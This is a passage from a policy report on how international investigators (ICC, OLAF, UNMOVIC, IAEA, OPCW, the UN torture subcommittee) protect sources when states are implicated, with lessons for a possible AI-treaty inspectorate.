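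In late 2025 about thirty people wanted by the court were still at large. One of them, Joseph Kony, the leader of a Ugandan rebel group, had been wanted since 2005. In November 2025 judges confirmed the charges against him after the court's first confirmation hearing without the suspect present, but they cannot try him until he appears. For the hearing, the Prosecutor had to disclose evidence to lawyers representing Kony's interests. Witnesses may therefore face some of the risks of disclosure years before a trial, or even if there is never a trial.

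The court's recent experience shows that a legal duty to arrest someone can have little effect. In the table, "referred" means that the judges reported the state to the Assembly of States Parties, through the same procedure as in the Kenyan case.

| State | Person wanted | What the state did | What the judges did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, which left the treaty in 2019 | Rodrigo Duterte, its former president | Arrested and surrendered him in March 2025 | Took custody of him |
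| Mongolia, a member | Vladimir Putin, president of Russia | Received him as a guest in September 2024 | Found non-compliance and referred Mongolia in October 2024 |
| Hungary, a member at the time | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | Received him as a guest in April 2025 | Found non-compliance and referred Hungary in July 2025 |
| Italy, a member | Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan prison official | Arrested him in January 2025, then released him and flew him home | Found non-compliance in October 2025 and postponed the question of referral |

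The judges had secretly issued Duterte's warrant on 7 March 2025, over killings in his campaign against drugs. Philippine police arrested him at Manila airport four days later, and he left for The Hague the same night. The government said it was acting on a request from Interpol, the international police organisation. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had earlier refused to help the court, but his alliance with the Duterte family had since collapsed. Duterte's arrest therefore does not show that the Philippines would have surrendered an ally of the president.

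Mongolia and Hungary both received serving leaders, whose cases raise questions of immunity that Njeem's did not. Mongolia also depends heavily on Russia for fuel. Hungary announced during Netanyahu's visit that it would leave the court, and gave formal notice in June 2025. Under the court's treaty, a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice and does not cancel duties that arose earlier. The judges made their finding more than three months after Netanyahu had gone home.

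The Italian case was probably the most dangerous for witnesses. The court issued the warrant on 18 January 2025 over alleged murder, torture and sexual violence in a prison in Tripoli, and police in Turin arrested Njeem the next day. A court in Rome released him on 21 January because the police had not followed the correct procedure with the justice ministry. Italy then flew him back to Libya on a government aircraft. He now knew about the case against him and was in the same city as many people who could testify about the prison. If Italy had never arrested him, the warrant might have stayed secret for longer. Libyan authorities detained him that November, but the witnesses could not have counted on that in January.

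Before asking for an arrest, the court should therefore find out which national official has to approve it and what could lead a judge to release the suspect. Witnesses who would be in danger if he came home need protection before the police arrest him. This is difficult if the court learns of a suspect's travel only a day in advance, as can happen with sealed warrants.

### What the case file gives away

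A cooperation request may cover only one room or one logbook, but a file for prosecution describes the whole investigation and can expose a source even if it doesn't name her. Suppose an OLAF report begins with the date the office received the information, 3 March. A suspect who refused to promote his deputy in late February could guess that she was the source.

Annexes need particular care because they are often original documents. Investigators might remove annex 7 to protect a source but forget to renumber the others, and the defence lawyer will ask what was in annex 7. A printed email can show who received it, and a photograph may include a desk that colleagues recognise. Before a handover, someone who did not work on the case should read the file as the suspect would and try to identify the source.

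Investigators also lose control over who reads the file. In most EU countries, EU law entitles defendants or their lawyers to see the material evidence by the time the case goes to court. Judges can withhold part of it if disclosure would seriously endanger someone, but only if the trial remains fair. In some countries, an injured party can join the criminal proceedings and ask to read the file. In a subsidy fraud case, the injured party may be the ministry that paid the grant, so any officials there who helped the fraudster could see the file.

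Panait describes another problem. A national authority may give OLAF information that it doesn't want passed on, and OLAF may then find that its evidence of a crime in a second country rests largely on this information. Respecting the restriction leaves the second country's prosecutor with a weak case, but ignoring it may lead the first authority to share less next time. Investigators can avoid some of these conflicts by asking, when they first receive a document, which prosecutors may see it.

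Independent evidence can help protect the source here, as it can with cooperation requests. If a bank record is enough for the prosecutor, OLAF can withhold the source's statement, unless national law requires investigators to hand over everything they have. Investigators should check the law before they interview the source, because it determines how much confidentiality they can promise.

### OLAF and the journalist's papers

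OLAF once endangered a journalist's sources by handing over a case in which it was trying to identify one of them. In February and March 2002 Hans-Martin Tillack, the Brussels correspondent of the German magazine *Stern*, published two articles based on confidential OLAF documents about alleged irregularities in EU institutions. OLAF opened an internal investigation to find out who had leaked the documents. It suspected that Tillack had paid an official €8,000 for information, but it could not identify the official.

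In February 2004 OLAF passed its suspicions to the Belgian judicial authorities, who opened a criminal investigation into bribery and breach of professional secrecy. On 19 March Belgian police searched Tillack's home and office. They took sixteen crates of papers, two boxes of files, two computers, four mobile phones and a metal cabinet. These contained almost all his working material, so the police could have identified sources who had nothing to do with OLAF.

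Tillack challenged the handover in the EU's courts. In 2006 the Court of First Instance ruled that it could not annul OLAF's decision to forward the information, because the decision had no binding legal effect and the Belgian authorities were free to decide how to respond. The judges also rejected his claim for damages, partly because he had not shown that OLAF's action had directly caused the harm. Under this reasoning, OLAF was not responsible for what the prosecutor did, because it could not compel the prosecutor to act.

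He had more success against Belgium. On 27 November 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the searches had violated his freedom of expression. The searches were meant to identify his source, and the bribery allegation rested on vague, uncorroborated rumours. The judges held that a journalist's right to protect sources did not depend on whether those sources had acted lawfully. They awarded him €10,000 in damages and €30,000 for costs.

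The Strasbourg court could judge only Belgium's conduct, because the EU had not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Belgian authorities were therefore legally responsible for searches that OLAF had prompted. They could have asked OLAF for its evidence of the payment before they sent in the police. The EU Ombudsman had criticised OLAF in 2003 for publicly suggesting bribery without an adequate factual basis, months before OLAF took the suspicion to the Belgian authorities.

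## Who is accused, and why it changes the state's role

Sanjaya Bahel worked for the UN, and Vialto Consulting worked on an EU-funded project. Neither was carrying out a government's orders. International bodies differ in how much they investigate staff and contractors like these rather than governments. The experience of a body that investigates only staff and contractors may have little bearing on a treaty that governments themselves might break.

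### How far the claim holds

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has a mandate to investigate "violations of United Nations regulations, rules and pertinent administrative issuances" (quoted in Fox, Münch and Othman, 2000, *Strengthening the Investigations Function in United Nations System Organizations*). These rules bind the UN's employees, and investigations can extend to its suppliers and consultants. A government cannot break a staff rule, but it may protect an official who does.

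The claim is mostly true of OLAF, which usually investigates EU staff or whoever received the money. OLAF's report for 2025 describes two linked Norwegian companies that claimed over €2.9 million in research funding although they lacked the finances and resources to carry out the projects.

But OLAF sometimes checks what governments themselves have reported. The EU's €648 billion COVID recovery fund pays member states for reaching agreed targets instead of reimbursing their bills. In Sweden, OLAF found that some buildings initially counted towards a broadband target had already been connected under earlier investments. The authority in charge had no reliable database of connected buildings. This looks more like poor record-keeping than deceit, but treaty inspectors would also have to check whether a state had done what it reported.

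The ICC tries individuals, and the Rome Statute does not affect the separate responsibility of states. The judges cannot fine a government or order it to change a policy. However, the definitions of some crimes refer to a state's conduct. A leader can commit the crime of aggression only if his state has committed an act of aggression. An attack on civilians can amount to a crime against humanity only if it follows the policy of a state or an organisation. To convict a minister, the judges may therefore have to decide what his government did.

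*Cooperation and the International Criminal Court* (Birkett, 2014) summarises a workshop of 26 experts at which it was suggested that states commit or take part in 90% of the crimes the court deals with. The summary gives no basis for that figure, but the experts sensibly concluded from it that the state whose help the court needs most is the one most closely connected with the crime.

The claim is wrong for UN commissions of inquiry, because they often investigate the government itself. A commission can conclude that security forces tortured prisoners as a matter of policy without knowing which minister approved it.

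### Four kinds of accused

The same body can investigate very different people, so the table sorts cases by who is accused and shows the usual position for each kind.

| Accused | Where the investigator's authority comes from | The state's position | Who holds the evidence | Penalty without the state's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own staff | Employment, under the organisation's rules | Usually a bystander | Mostly the organisation | Dismissal, demotion or deductions from pay |
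| A contractor or grant recipient | Contract, and EU statute for companies in member states | Victim if its own money was involved, otherwise a bystander | The company and its bank | Loss of the contract and exclusion from future ones |
| A national official acting for private gain | EU statute in member states; elsewhere, treaty or consent | Victim, though the official's colleagues may handle the case | The official's ministry or agency, and his bank | None for the official; a funder can withhold money from the state |
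| An official or company carrying out state policy | Treaty consent, or a mandate from a UN body | Accused | The government, or a company it controls | Published findings; a trial only if another state makes the arrest |

A dismissal from the UN can stand even if a national court acquits the staff member, according to a 1988 ruling by the UN's administrative tribunal that Fox and colleagues cite. But one senior UN official told them he was surprised to learn, when he took office, that dishonest staff risked only their jobs. The UN may need a national court to convict a staff member of theft before it can seize his house.

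When somebody misuses public money for private gain, the state can be the investigators' best ally, because it may have its own reasons to want the facts, as Italy did in a case about a motorway. Work on the motorway had stalled for years when Italy's anti-corruption authority began an enquiry, which led to an OLAF investigation. Italian courts convicted people connected with the organisation that had received the EU money. OLAF found that the organisation's president was also providing services to a subcontractor on the project. OLAF says it recommended recovering about €25.6 million and asked Italy's Court of Auditors to start proceedings over the damage to state revenues.

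From outside, it can be hard to tell corruption from state policy. Suppose customs officers keep letting banned goods through a port. They may be taking bribes, or their ministry may have told them to allow it. A letter to the ministry could bring help if the officers are corrupt, but if they are following orders, it warns the people behind the scheme. A private AI lab that exceeded a treaty limit would raise the same doubt about what its government knew.

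Investigators should therefore write their first request as if the government were involved, unless they have good evidence that it isn't. This will sometimes slow a case in which honest officials would have helped, but that is usually a smaller loss than exposing a source.

### Why dismissal and withheld payments rarely work on governments

An employer or a funder can act even if the accused denies everything, because it can stop providing the job or money that the accused depends on. The Norwegian companies could dispute OLAF's findings, but the EU could still keep about €700,000 that it had not yet paid. A dismissed UN official can appeal, but he remains dismissed while he does.

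A government accused of breaking a treaty depends much less on the inspectors. It doesn't work for them, and it probably pays part of their budget, so it may be able to threaten their funding. If it denies the breach, it can stay a member and keep voting while the other members decide whom to believe. It may also value the banned programme more than anything the inspectors' organisation could take away. Other countries can impose sanctions, but they will weigh their own trade and alliances first, and the inspectors cannot order them to act.

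The EU is a partial exception, because it pays large sums to governments. In June 2025 it fined Greece €392 million over mismanagement at OPEKEPE, the agency that pays out EU farm aid there, according to The Cattle Site's *EU prosecutor seeks probe into Greek farm aid scandal* (2026). The fine covered 2016 to 2023, and the agency handles more than €2 billion a year. On those figures, the fine was less than 2.5% of the aid the agency handled in that period.

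The EU can also withhold much larger amounts. Under the 2020 Conditionality Regulation, member governments can vote by a qualified majority to suspend payments if breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary. Two years later, the Commission still thought Hungary's reforms were insufficient. This kind of pressure works slowly, and only on a government that wants the money. The countries best able to run a large secret AI programme would probably be among those that need the money least.

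Even a funder's power over a government is limited. Where fraud affected projects that counted towards a recovery fund target, OLAF found that other projects had replaced them, so the state still met the target. The EU did not pay for the fraudulent projects, but the state could still collect the full payment.

### When the officials who should help are implicated

An EU fraud case can resemble a case against a hostile government, because the suspects may be officials in the national authorities that manage most EU spending, rather than contractors. These authorities choose the projects, pay out the money and report the results to the Commission, an arrangement called shared management. OLAF says around 70% of EU programmes and policies are run this way. The European Commission counts 72 agencies that pay farm subsidies, and 380 authorities that manage regional and social programmes in the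 2021–2027 budget period. If one of these bodies is corrupt, OLAF may have to ask the people it suspects, or their colleagues, for the files.

In farming, fisheries and customs cases, OLAF can join a national inspection that it has requested and use the national inspectors' powers, according to *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System*. This helps if the inspectors are honest, but if they are protecting someone, OLAF has shown them where it wants to look by requesting the inspection.

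Corrupt officials are also unlikely to report themselves. The European Court of Auditors found a large gap in some member states between the share of the EU budget they managed and the number of fraud cases reported. The Commission had not examined why. Few reports could mean that officials spend the money honestly or that they don't look for fraud. Private parties sent 55% of the allegations that OLAF registered from 2022 to 2024, so individual sources matter a great deal where an administration won't examine its own conduct.

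A suspect can come to lead the government that receives the report, as happened in the Czech case known as Stork's Nest. Prosecutors allege that Andrej Babiš, a billionaire, hid his ownership of a firm to obtain a €2 million EU subsidy meant for small businesses. The subsidy, for a hotel and conference centre, was granted in 2008, before he entered politics. He denies wrongdoing. He was prime minister when OLAF sent its report to the Czech finance ministry on 28 December 2017, according to Agence Europe's *OLAF submits investigation report on Stork Nest affair* (2018).

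The Czech news agency CTK reported that the ministry published only a short conclusion from the 50-page report. A governor from Babiš's own party headed the regional committee that was due to consider removing the project from EU funding. Even so, the finance minister in Babiš's government acknowledged that OLAF's conclusions were "pretty clear", according to Radio Prague International's *Czech ministry releases short conclusion of Stork’s Nest fraud report*. Babiš's business group later returned the subsidy, according to The Republic, an American newspaper. The funder therefore had some success even though the man accused was leading the government.

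Parliament blocked the criminal case against Babiš. Under the Czech constitution, prosecutors need the consent of a member's chamber to bring a case against him, and a refusal blocks the case for the rest of his mandate, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a decision on immunity. An appeals court overturned Babiš's acquittal in 2025. In March 2026 his coalition in the lower house voted against allowing a retrial, which protects him until the parliamentary term ends in 2029, according to Lopatka (2026) in *Czech parliament votes to shield PM Babis from trial*. The European Parliament had already lifted the immunity of his former associate Jana Nagyová, who signed the subsidy request, so she still faces a retrial.

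In June 2019 Babiš also told parliament that an EU audit that examined his business was "an attack on the Czech Republic", according to the news site EUobserver. Once a prime minister says this, an official who helps the investigators may appear disloyal, even though the original allegation concerned one man's private gain.

In Greece, the EPPO is investigating suspected organised fraud involving officials at OPEKEPE. Greek authorities put the losses at at least €23 million. Article 62 of the Greek constitution bars the prosecution of a member of parliament without parliament's permission (Anagnostopoulos and Akrida, *Financial Crime 2026*, 2026). On 1 April 2026, the European Chief Prosecutor asked parliament to lift the immunity of 11 members (EPPO, *Greece*, 2026). Parliament agreed later that month. The politicians themselves had asked for this to clear their names, Euronews (2026) reported.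 In July, the EPPO indicted four of them, along with 18 other people, and dismissed the allegations against the other seven (EPPO, 2026).

A parliament that allows one prosecution can still make later ones harder. Between the vote and the indictments, Greece created special rules of criminal procedure for felonies by members of parliament. The European Chief Prosecutor complained to the Commission that the change harmed her office's work and invoked the Conditionality Regulation (EPPO, *Statement regarding recent developments affecting the effective and independent functioning*, 2026).

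These cases considerably narrow the gap in protecting sources, because European investigators already have to approach ministries and parliaments where some people want to protect the accused. But other parts of both states worked against the suspects: Czech police and prosecutors pursued a sitting prime minister, and the EPPO's prosecutors in Athens could bring charges in Greek courts. By contrast, if a government has approved a secret programme, the police and prosecutors answer to the people who approved it, and helping foreign investigators may even be a crime under its secrecy laws.

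### What Article 27 changes

The ICC does not need a parliament's permission to prosecute. Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, the treaty applies equally to everyone, including heads of state, ministers and members of parliament. Under the same article, immunities and special procedural rules attached to an office, whether in national or international law, do not bar the court from exercising its jurisdiction. The vote that stopped Babiš's retrial would therefore not have barred an ICC case. Article 27 also allowed judges to issue warrants for al-Bashir, Putin and Netanyahu while each was in office.

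The court still depends on states to make arrests, however, and Mongolia and Hungary both let visiting suspects leave. Article 98 also stops the court from requesting a surrender that would force a state to breach its duty to respect a third country's immunity. In 2019 the court's appeals judges held that this did not excuse Jordan, a member state, from arresting al-Bashir when he visited. Some governments and lawyers still dispute that reasoning, especially for leaders of countries outside the treaty.

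Removing a leader's immunity doesn't give the court his records either. Kenyatta could not use his office to block the case against him, but his government held many of the files the Prosecutor wanted. At the workshop Birkett described, one participant thought Kenyatta's case showed how hard it is to prosecute someone who controls the state. Another blamed poor preparation by the Prosecutor. The judges' decisions on Kenya's conduct partly support both views.

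Article 27 is probably most useful once a leader has lost power. Workshop participants heard that states may be more willing to cooperate when the accused has lost an election, as in Côte d'Ivoire. Duterte's surrender and Sudan's change of policy after al-Bashir's fall fit this pattern. One suggestion was to encourage governments, while their relations with the court are good, to limit their own ability to refuse its requests, so that a later government finds it harder to obstruct the court.

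A prosecutor can sometimes wait many years for a trial, but an AI inspectorate trying to stop a banned programme could not, because the programme might be finished long before anyone was arrested. The prospect of a trial might still deter some officials from taking part, but only those who thought their government could fall or who expected to travel abroad.

### Which lessons survive when the state is accused

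Investigators can test any method used in staff cases by asking whether it would still work if the person reading the request wanted to identify the source and protect the programme.

Precautions against identifying a source generally still apply when the state is accused, because precise details narrow the list of suspects whether a company or a ministry is searching for the leak. Independent evidence from abroad becomes more valuable, since a ministry may also have border and telephone records to search. Broad requests still help to hide a source, but they achieve little when the accused collects the material, as the tampering in Moscow showed.

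Most of the remedies fail when the government itself is accused. Inspectors cannot dismiss a minister, and excluding a state laboratory from contracts has little effect if its government pays for everything. Referring the case would mean asking national prosecutors to charge people for following official instructions. Police protection would reveal the source's address to the government she had accused. Approaching a different ministry can work when one department is corrupt, but it is unsafe if the cabinet has approved the programme.

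Inspectors would have access to premises only as far as the treaty provides for it, because their organisation would not own the site or employ the people who run it. The government would have to agree in advance to let them enter each kind of site, and guards at the gate could still turn them away.

Confidentiality also needs stronger protection than in a staff case. Even if an inspectorate keeps a source's name out of every letter it sends, the accused state could learn it from inside, because it may have a seat on the governing board and citizens among the employees. The inspectorate would have to decide which board members and employees could see reports before it received any.

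## What bodies that investigate governments have learned

Several international bodies already investigate governments, sometimes with the government's own officials present. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq had wider legal powers than most of these bodies, but few Iraqis would speak to them alone.

### Private interviews in Iraq

In November 2002 the UN Security Council passed resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq after a gap of four years. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, looked for a nuclear programme. The resolution let both bodies interview whomever they chose, wherever they chose, without Iraqi officials present. They could also take a scientist and his family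 abroad to interview him.

These rights bound the Iraqi government but didn't oblige any scientist to accept an invitation. For the first two months, no scientist accepted one on UNMOVIC's terms.

| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked for a private interview | Private interviews held |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when the inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

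The January count comes from a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003). Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, gave the second count in a speech that accompanies his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives the final total.

Some of the people invited to interviews turned up and then objected to the terms. In January one man came to a Baghdad hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. In February a biologist and a missile expert both rejected the manner of their interviews, and the biologist also rejected the place, according to UN News's *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003). The IAEA did better, interviewing 17 people of its own choosing, but they too set conditions. At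 first they wanted an Iraqi observer present, but later they agreed to come alone if they could tape the conversation. Two eventually talked without a tape.

A tape could intimidate a scientist, because the security services might demand to hear it. But he could also use it to prove what he had not said. If inspectors had searched a hidden site a week after an unrecorded conversation with him, he would have had no way to disprove the suspicion that he had told them about it.

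No official heard the private interviews, but the inspectors announced them to the press. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reported that one senior scientist had talked for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half. A security officer would probably infer from a four-hour interview that the scientist had answered questions.

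The number of private interviews rose when the government changed its instructions. Iraq had reportedly discouraged scientists from meeting inspectors alone, but gave way by mid-February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. By March, officials seemed to be encouraging people not to ask for a government observer or a tape recording. Seven of the ten people who had agreed to be interviewed alone by 7 March did so in the preceding week, as an American-led army gathered on Iraq's borders. The new instructions helped the inspectors, but meant that most of these scientists were talking with their government's approval. Blix said after the war began that such interviews were always somewhat problematic, because people knew what "the brutal regime wanted them to say".

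Interviews abroad might have been more reliable, and Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he would soon request some. He had hesitated because of the practical and legal problems. A scientist might bring a large family, and the UN might have to look after them indefinitely. Relatives who stayed behind would be at the government's mercy. The IAEA had worked out arrangements for interviews outside Iraq, but the inspectors withdrew before either body held one.

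After the invasion, American-led search teams spent more than a year looking for stockpiles of banned weapons and found none. Many of the people who had refused a private interview therefore had no hidden weapons to reveal. They may have been protecting another secret or themselves. Investigators who treat a refusal as a sign of guilt could likewise wrongly suspect an engineer whose laboratory has followed the rules.

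The interviews UNMOVIC didn't have time for would probably have been the most useful. Iraq claimed that it had destroyed its weapons in 1991 but had few documents to prove it. In its last weeks in Iraq, UNMOVIC received lists of people who had taken part, including some who had destroyed anthrax. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix called these names the most interesting lead the inspectors could have pursued. He found it strange that officials could remember who had driven which load in 1991 but had kept no record of the quantities. By interviewing a dozen drivers separately, inspectors might have learned whether their accounts matched, without relying on any one of them.

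### Hussein Kamel's defection

Eight years earlier, inspectors had learned a great deal from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan, where UN inspectors interviewed him.

Much of what the inspectors learned came from Iraq's reaction after Kamel fled. The government could not know what he would say, so it decided to reveal a good deal first. It led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm, hundreds of thousands of pages in all, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. The documents showed that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, which it had denied, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb from material under IAEA safeguards.

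Blix told Arms Control Today that the papers were valuable as history but did not lead anybody to a hidden weapon. By then the IAEA had already removed the nuclear material from Iraq. In his view, the biggest nuclear revelations had come from patient discussions with Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a senior Iraqi scientist who had stayed in the country. But Kamel's defection showed that Iraq had lied, and the new information helped inspectors identify equipment that Iraq had used to make weapons.

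Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. The UN kept the record confidential. In August 2002 the American vice president, Dick Cheney, cited Kamel's testimony while arguing that Iraq was rebuilding its arsenal. The record became public only in early 2003, shortly before the war. By then confidentiality could no longer protect Kamel, and it had helped politicians quote him selectively. Inspectors can reduce this danger by publishing a summary that includes the evidence in the accused state's favour, as long as it doesn't identify anyone.

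Kamel was killed long before the argument about his testimony. He had failed to win the support of other Iraqi exiles, and Jordan had become less welcoming. In February 1996 he returned to Iraq after the government promised him a pardon. Gunmen killed him within days, in an attack that the government presented as his clan's revenge. He was a powerful man with crimes of his own to answer for, so his case is weak evidence of how a junior technician would fare. Still, he faced the consequences of talking to the inspectors long after they had got what they needed from a few hours of interviews. An inspectorate that relies on defectors should know where they will be living in a year's time, and who will talk to them when they think of going home.

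Governments with intelligence services can look after defectors better. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the convention, which provides for no inspections, had failed to detect the programme and that defectors exposed it. One of them, the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik, defected during a trip to Paris and London in 1989 and lived in Britain until his death in 2001. No treaty body existed to receive his account, so Britain and the United States decided what to do with it. They raised the matter privately with the Soviet leadership and told the public much later.

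### Intelligence from other governments

The IAEA often receives insider information through foreign intelligence services. For example, a technician tells a service about a hidden facility, and the service passes some of the information to the agency but usually withholds the technician's name. The agency then cannot leak the name, but it also cannot question the technician or judge whether he is honest.

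The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* explains why the agency needs outside tips. It compares routine inspections to a police patrol and tips to a fire alarm, a distinction it takes from a scholar named Mitchell. Routine inspectors mostly visit the places a state has declared, which is how Iraq kept its nuclear programme hidden until 1991. A tip can send them somewhere else. But governments that provide tips often have their own quarrels with the accused state, and may want something in return. If the agency acts on a false tip, it suffers politically.

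North Korea was the hardest test of what the agency could do with such a tip. In 1992 the agency's inspectors took samples that suggested the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite pictures then pointed to two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency, which Blix then led, requested a special inspection, a procedure for visiting places not covered by routine inspections when a state's explanations are inadequate.

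North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from an enemy. Blix showed the satellite pictures to the agency's governing board, which backed his request. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that obliged it to accept inspections. The board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which urged it to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, and in a 1994 deal the United States agreed to let it put off the inspection for years. The inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

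The agency's evidence was unusually good. Its own samples supported the American pictures, and it could show the pictures to sceptical governments without endangering anyone. A confidential report from a Yongbyon engineer would have been much harder to use, because the board would have wanted to know who he was and why it should believe him. Even so, North Korea did not let the agency in. The agency did establish publicly that North Korea was refusing a legitimate request. This started a diplomatic crisis, but it was not enough to resolve it.

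In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group linked to the Mojahedin-e Khalq, revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Panel on Fissile Materials mentions credible evidence that a foreign government had given the group the information. Passing it through the group made the original source harder to identify, because the Iranian authorities had to consider infiltration by the exiles as well as by foreign spies. Inspectors visited the site in early 2003, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the agency found Iran had broken its obligations.

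A few years later, several governments gave the agency documents about alleged Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Some of these governments did not let the agency give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it had not seen. Iran may have been stalling, but an innocent government would have had the same complaint. The ICC's judges could halt the Lubanga trial when the defence was not allowed to see confidential documents, but the IAEA had to keep questioning Iran about evidence it could only partly reveal.

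Relations between Iran and the agency broke down in 2025. In June, Iranian officials said they had obtained a collection of Israeli documents. Iranian media claimed these showed that the agency had passed confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists during the war that followed. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, denied that its reporting had prepared the way for the attack.

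Iran has not proved its claim about the names, and Israel had other ways of learning them. Fereydoon Abbasi, one of the scientists killed, had been on a public UN sanctions list since 2007, and Israeli agents had taken a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. But as long as the accusation might be true, an Iranian physicist is safer not meeting an inspector.

The accusation also gave Iran's government a reason to limit inspections. A law that took effect on 2 July suspended cooperation until Iran was satisfied that its facilities and scientists were safe, and the agency's inspectors left two days later. Some returned in August. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium. At the end of 2025, inspectors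 had not returned to the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States had bombed.

An inspectorate can't prevent such accusations, but it can prepare for them by recording everyone who opens a file containing names. It can then investigate a suspected leak and show the result to an outside auditor. It should also avoid collecting names it doesn't need, because a list of the people who work in a building may help inspectors plan interviews but would also help an assassin find targets.

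### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention gives OPCW inspectors an explicit right to interview people who work at a site, but representatives of the inspected state must be present and can object to questions that they consider irrelevant. An employee can confirm how many reactors a building contains, but is unlikely to reveal in front of those representatives that managers removed one the night before.

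These interviews work best on questions whose answers can be checked. Inspectors might ask three shift supervisors separately how long a production run takes, then compare the answers with the site's electricity use. If the figures don't match, the inspectors have a lead that no single employee gave them.

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requested by one member state against another. The accused state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The requesting state can hold back the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive, so the accused state has little time to clear the site or look for an informant.

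No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that states tend not to use these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Accusers also have other reasons to hesitate. An accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal how it found out. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect appears cleared.

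This is a serious weakness for a source inside the accused state. The OPCW cannot launch a challenge inspection based on a chemist's letter, so the chemist has to persuade a foreign government to request one. Telling a foreign government about a weapons programme is also much closer to the ordinary meaning of espionage than writing to a treaty body is.

Inspectors investigated the use of chemical weapons in Syria through other procedures. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered its declared stockpile. But OPCW staff kept finding gaps in its declaration, and chemical attacks continued. Bashar al-Assad's government refused entry to the team charged with identifying the perpetrators. The team used witness accounts, samples, munition fragments and imagery to attribute several attacks to Syrian forces. In 2021 the member states suspended some of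 Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote.

Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general met the new authorities in Damascus two months later, and from March 2025 his teams visited places that the old government had never declared. They could also talk to people who had worked in the weapons programme. As in Sudan, investigators got in because the government had changed. By then, more than a decade had passed since some of the attacks, and looters and Israeli air strikes had already reached some of the sites.

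Insiders still face risks after the change of government, but the risks are different. A chemist who once feared Assad's security services might now fear prosecution for filling the bombs. He may still be willing to talk, but he will first want to know whether the inspectors will give his statement to a Syrian prosecutor. UNITAD, the UN team in Iraq, ran into problems because it had not settled that question with its hosts in advance.

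### Calling off a visit to protect prisoners

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visits prisons, police cells and other places of detention in states that have joined an optional protocol to the UN's torture convention. Under the protocol, the Subcommittee's members can choose where to go and whom to interview, and they can speak to prisoners without guards listening. The protocol also forbids the authorities to punish anyone for talking to the Subcommittee. The Subcommittee gives the state a confidential report and normally publishes it only if the state asks.

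After the visitors leave, the prisoners they interviewed are still held by guards who saw who went into the room and how long each person stayed. Visitors can partly hide a source by speaking to everyone in a wing for a similar length of time, but that takes many hours and doesn't help much if the authorities are willing to punish the whole wing.

In October 2017 the Subcommittee suspended a visit to Rwanda. It said the authorities had obstructed its access to some places of detention and its efforts to keep some interviews confidential, and that people it had interviewed might face reprisals. This was the third visit the Subcommittee had suspended in ten years, after Azerbaijan in 2014 and Ukraine in 2016. Both countries later let it return and complete its work. Rwanda did not offer terms the Subcommittee could accept, and in 2018 the Subcommittee cancelled the rest of the visit.

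Suspending the visit kept more prisoners from taking the risk of speaking to the Subcommittee, but it may have done little for those who had already spoken, since nobody from the Subcommittee was left to check on them. An investigating body can reduce this problem by asking for its conditions before the first interview and starting at the site where it expects the most trouble. If guards there insist on listening to interviews, it can leave before many people have put themselves at risk by speaking.

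The Subcommittee could suspend its work without giving up its purpose, which is to prevent abuse over many years. An inspectorate trying to stop a banned programme would be under more pressure to continue. A government that knew inspectors would leave at the first sign of intimidation could also end an inspection by frightening one witness. Inspectors should therefore be able to stop interviewing people while continuing to examine records and equipment.

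### Investigating from outside

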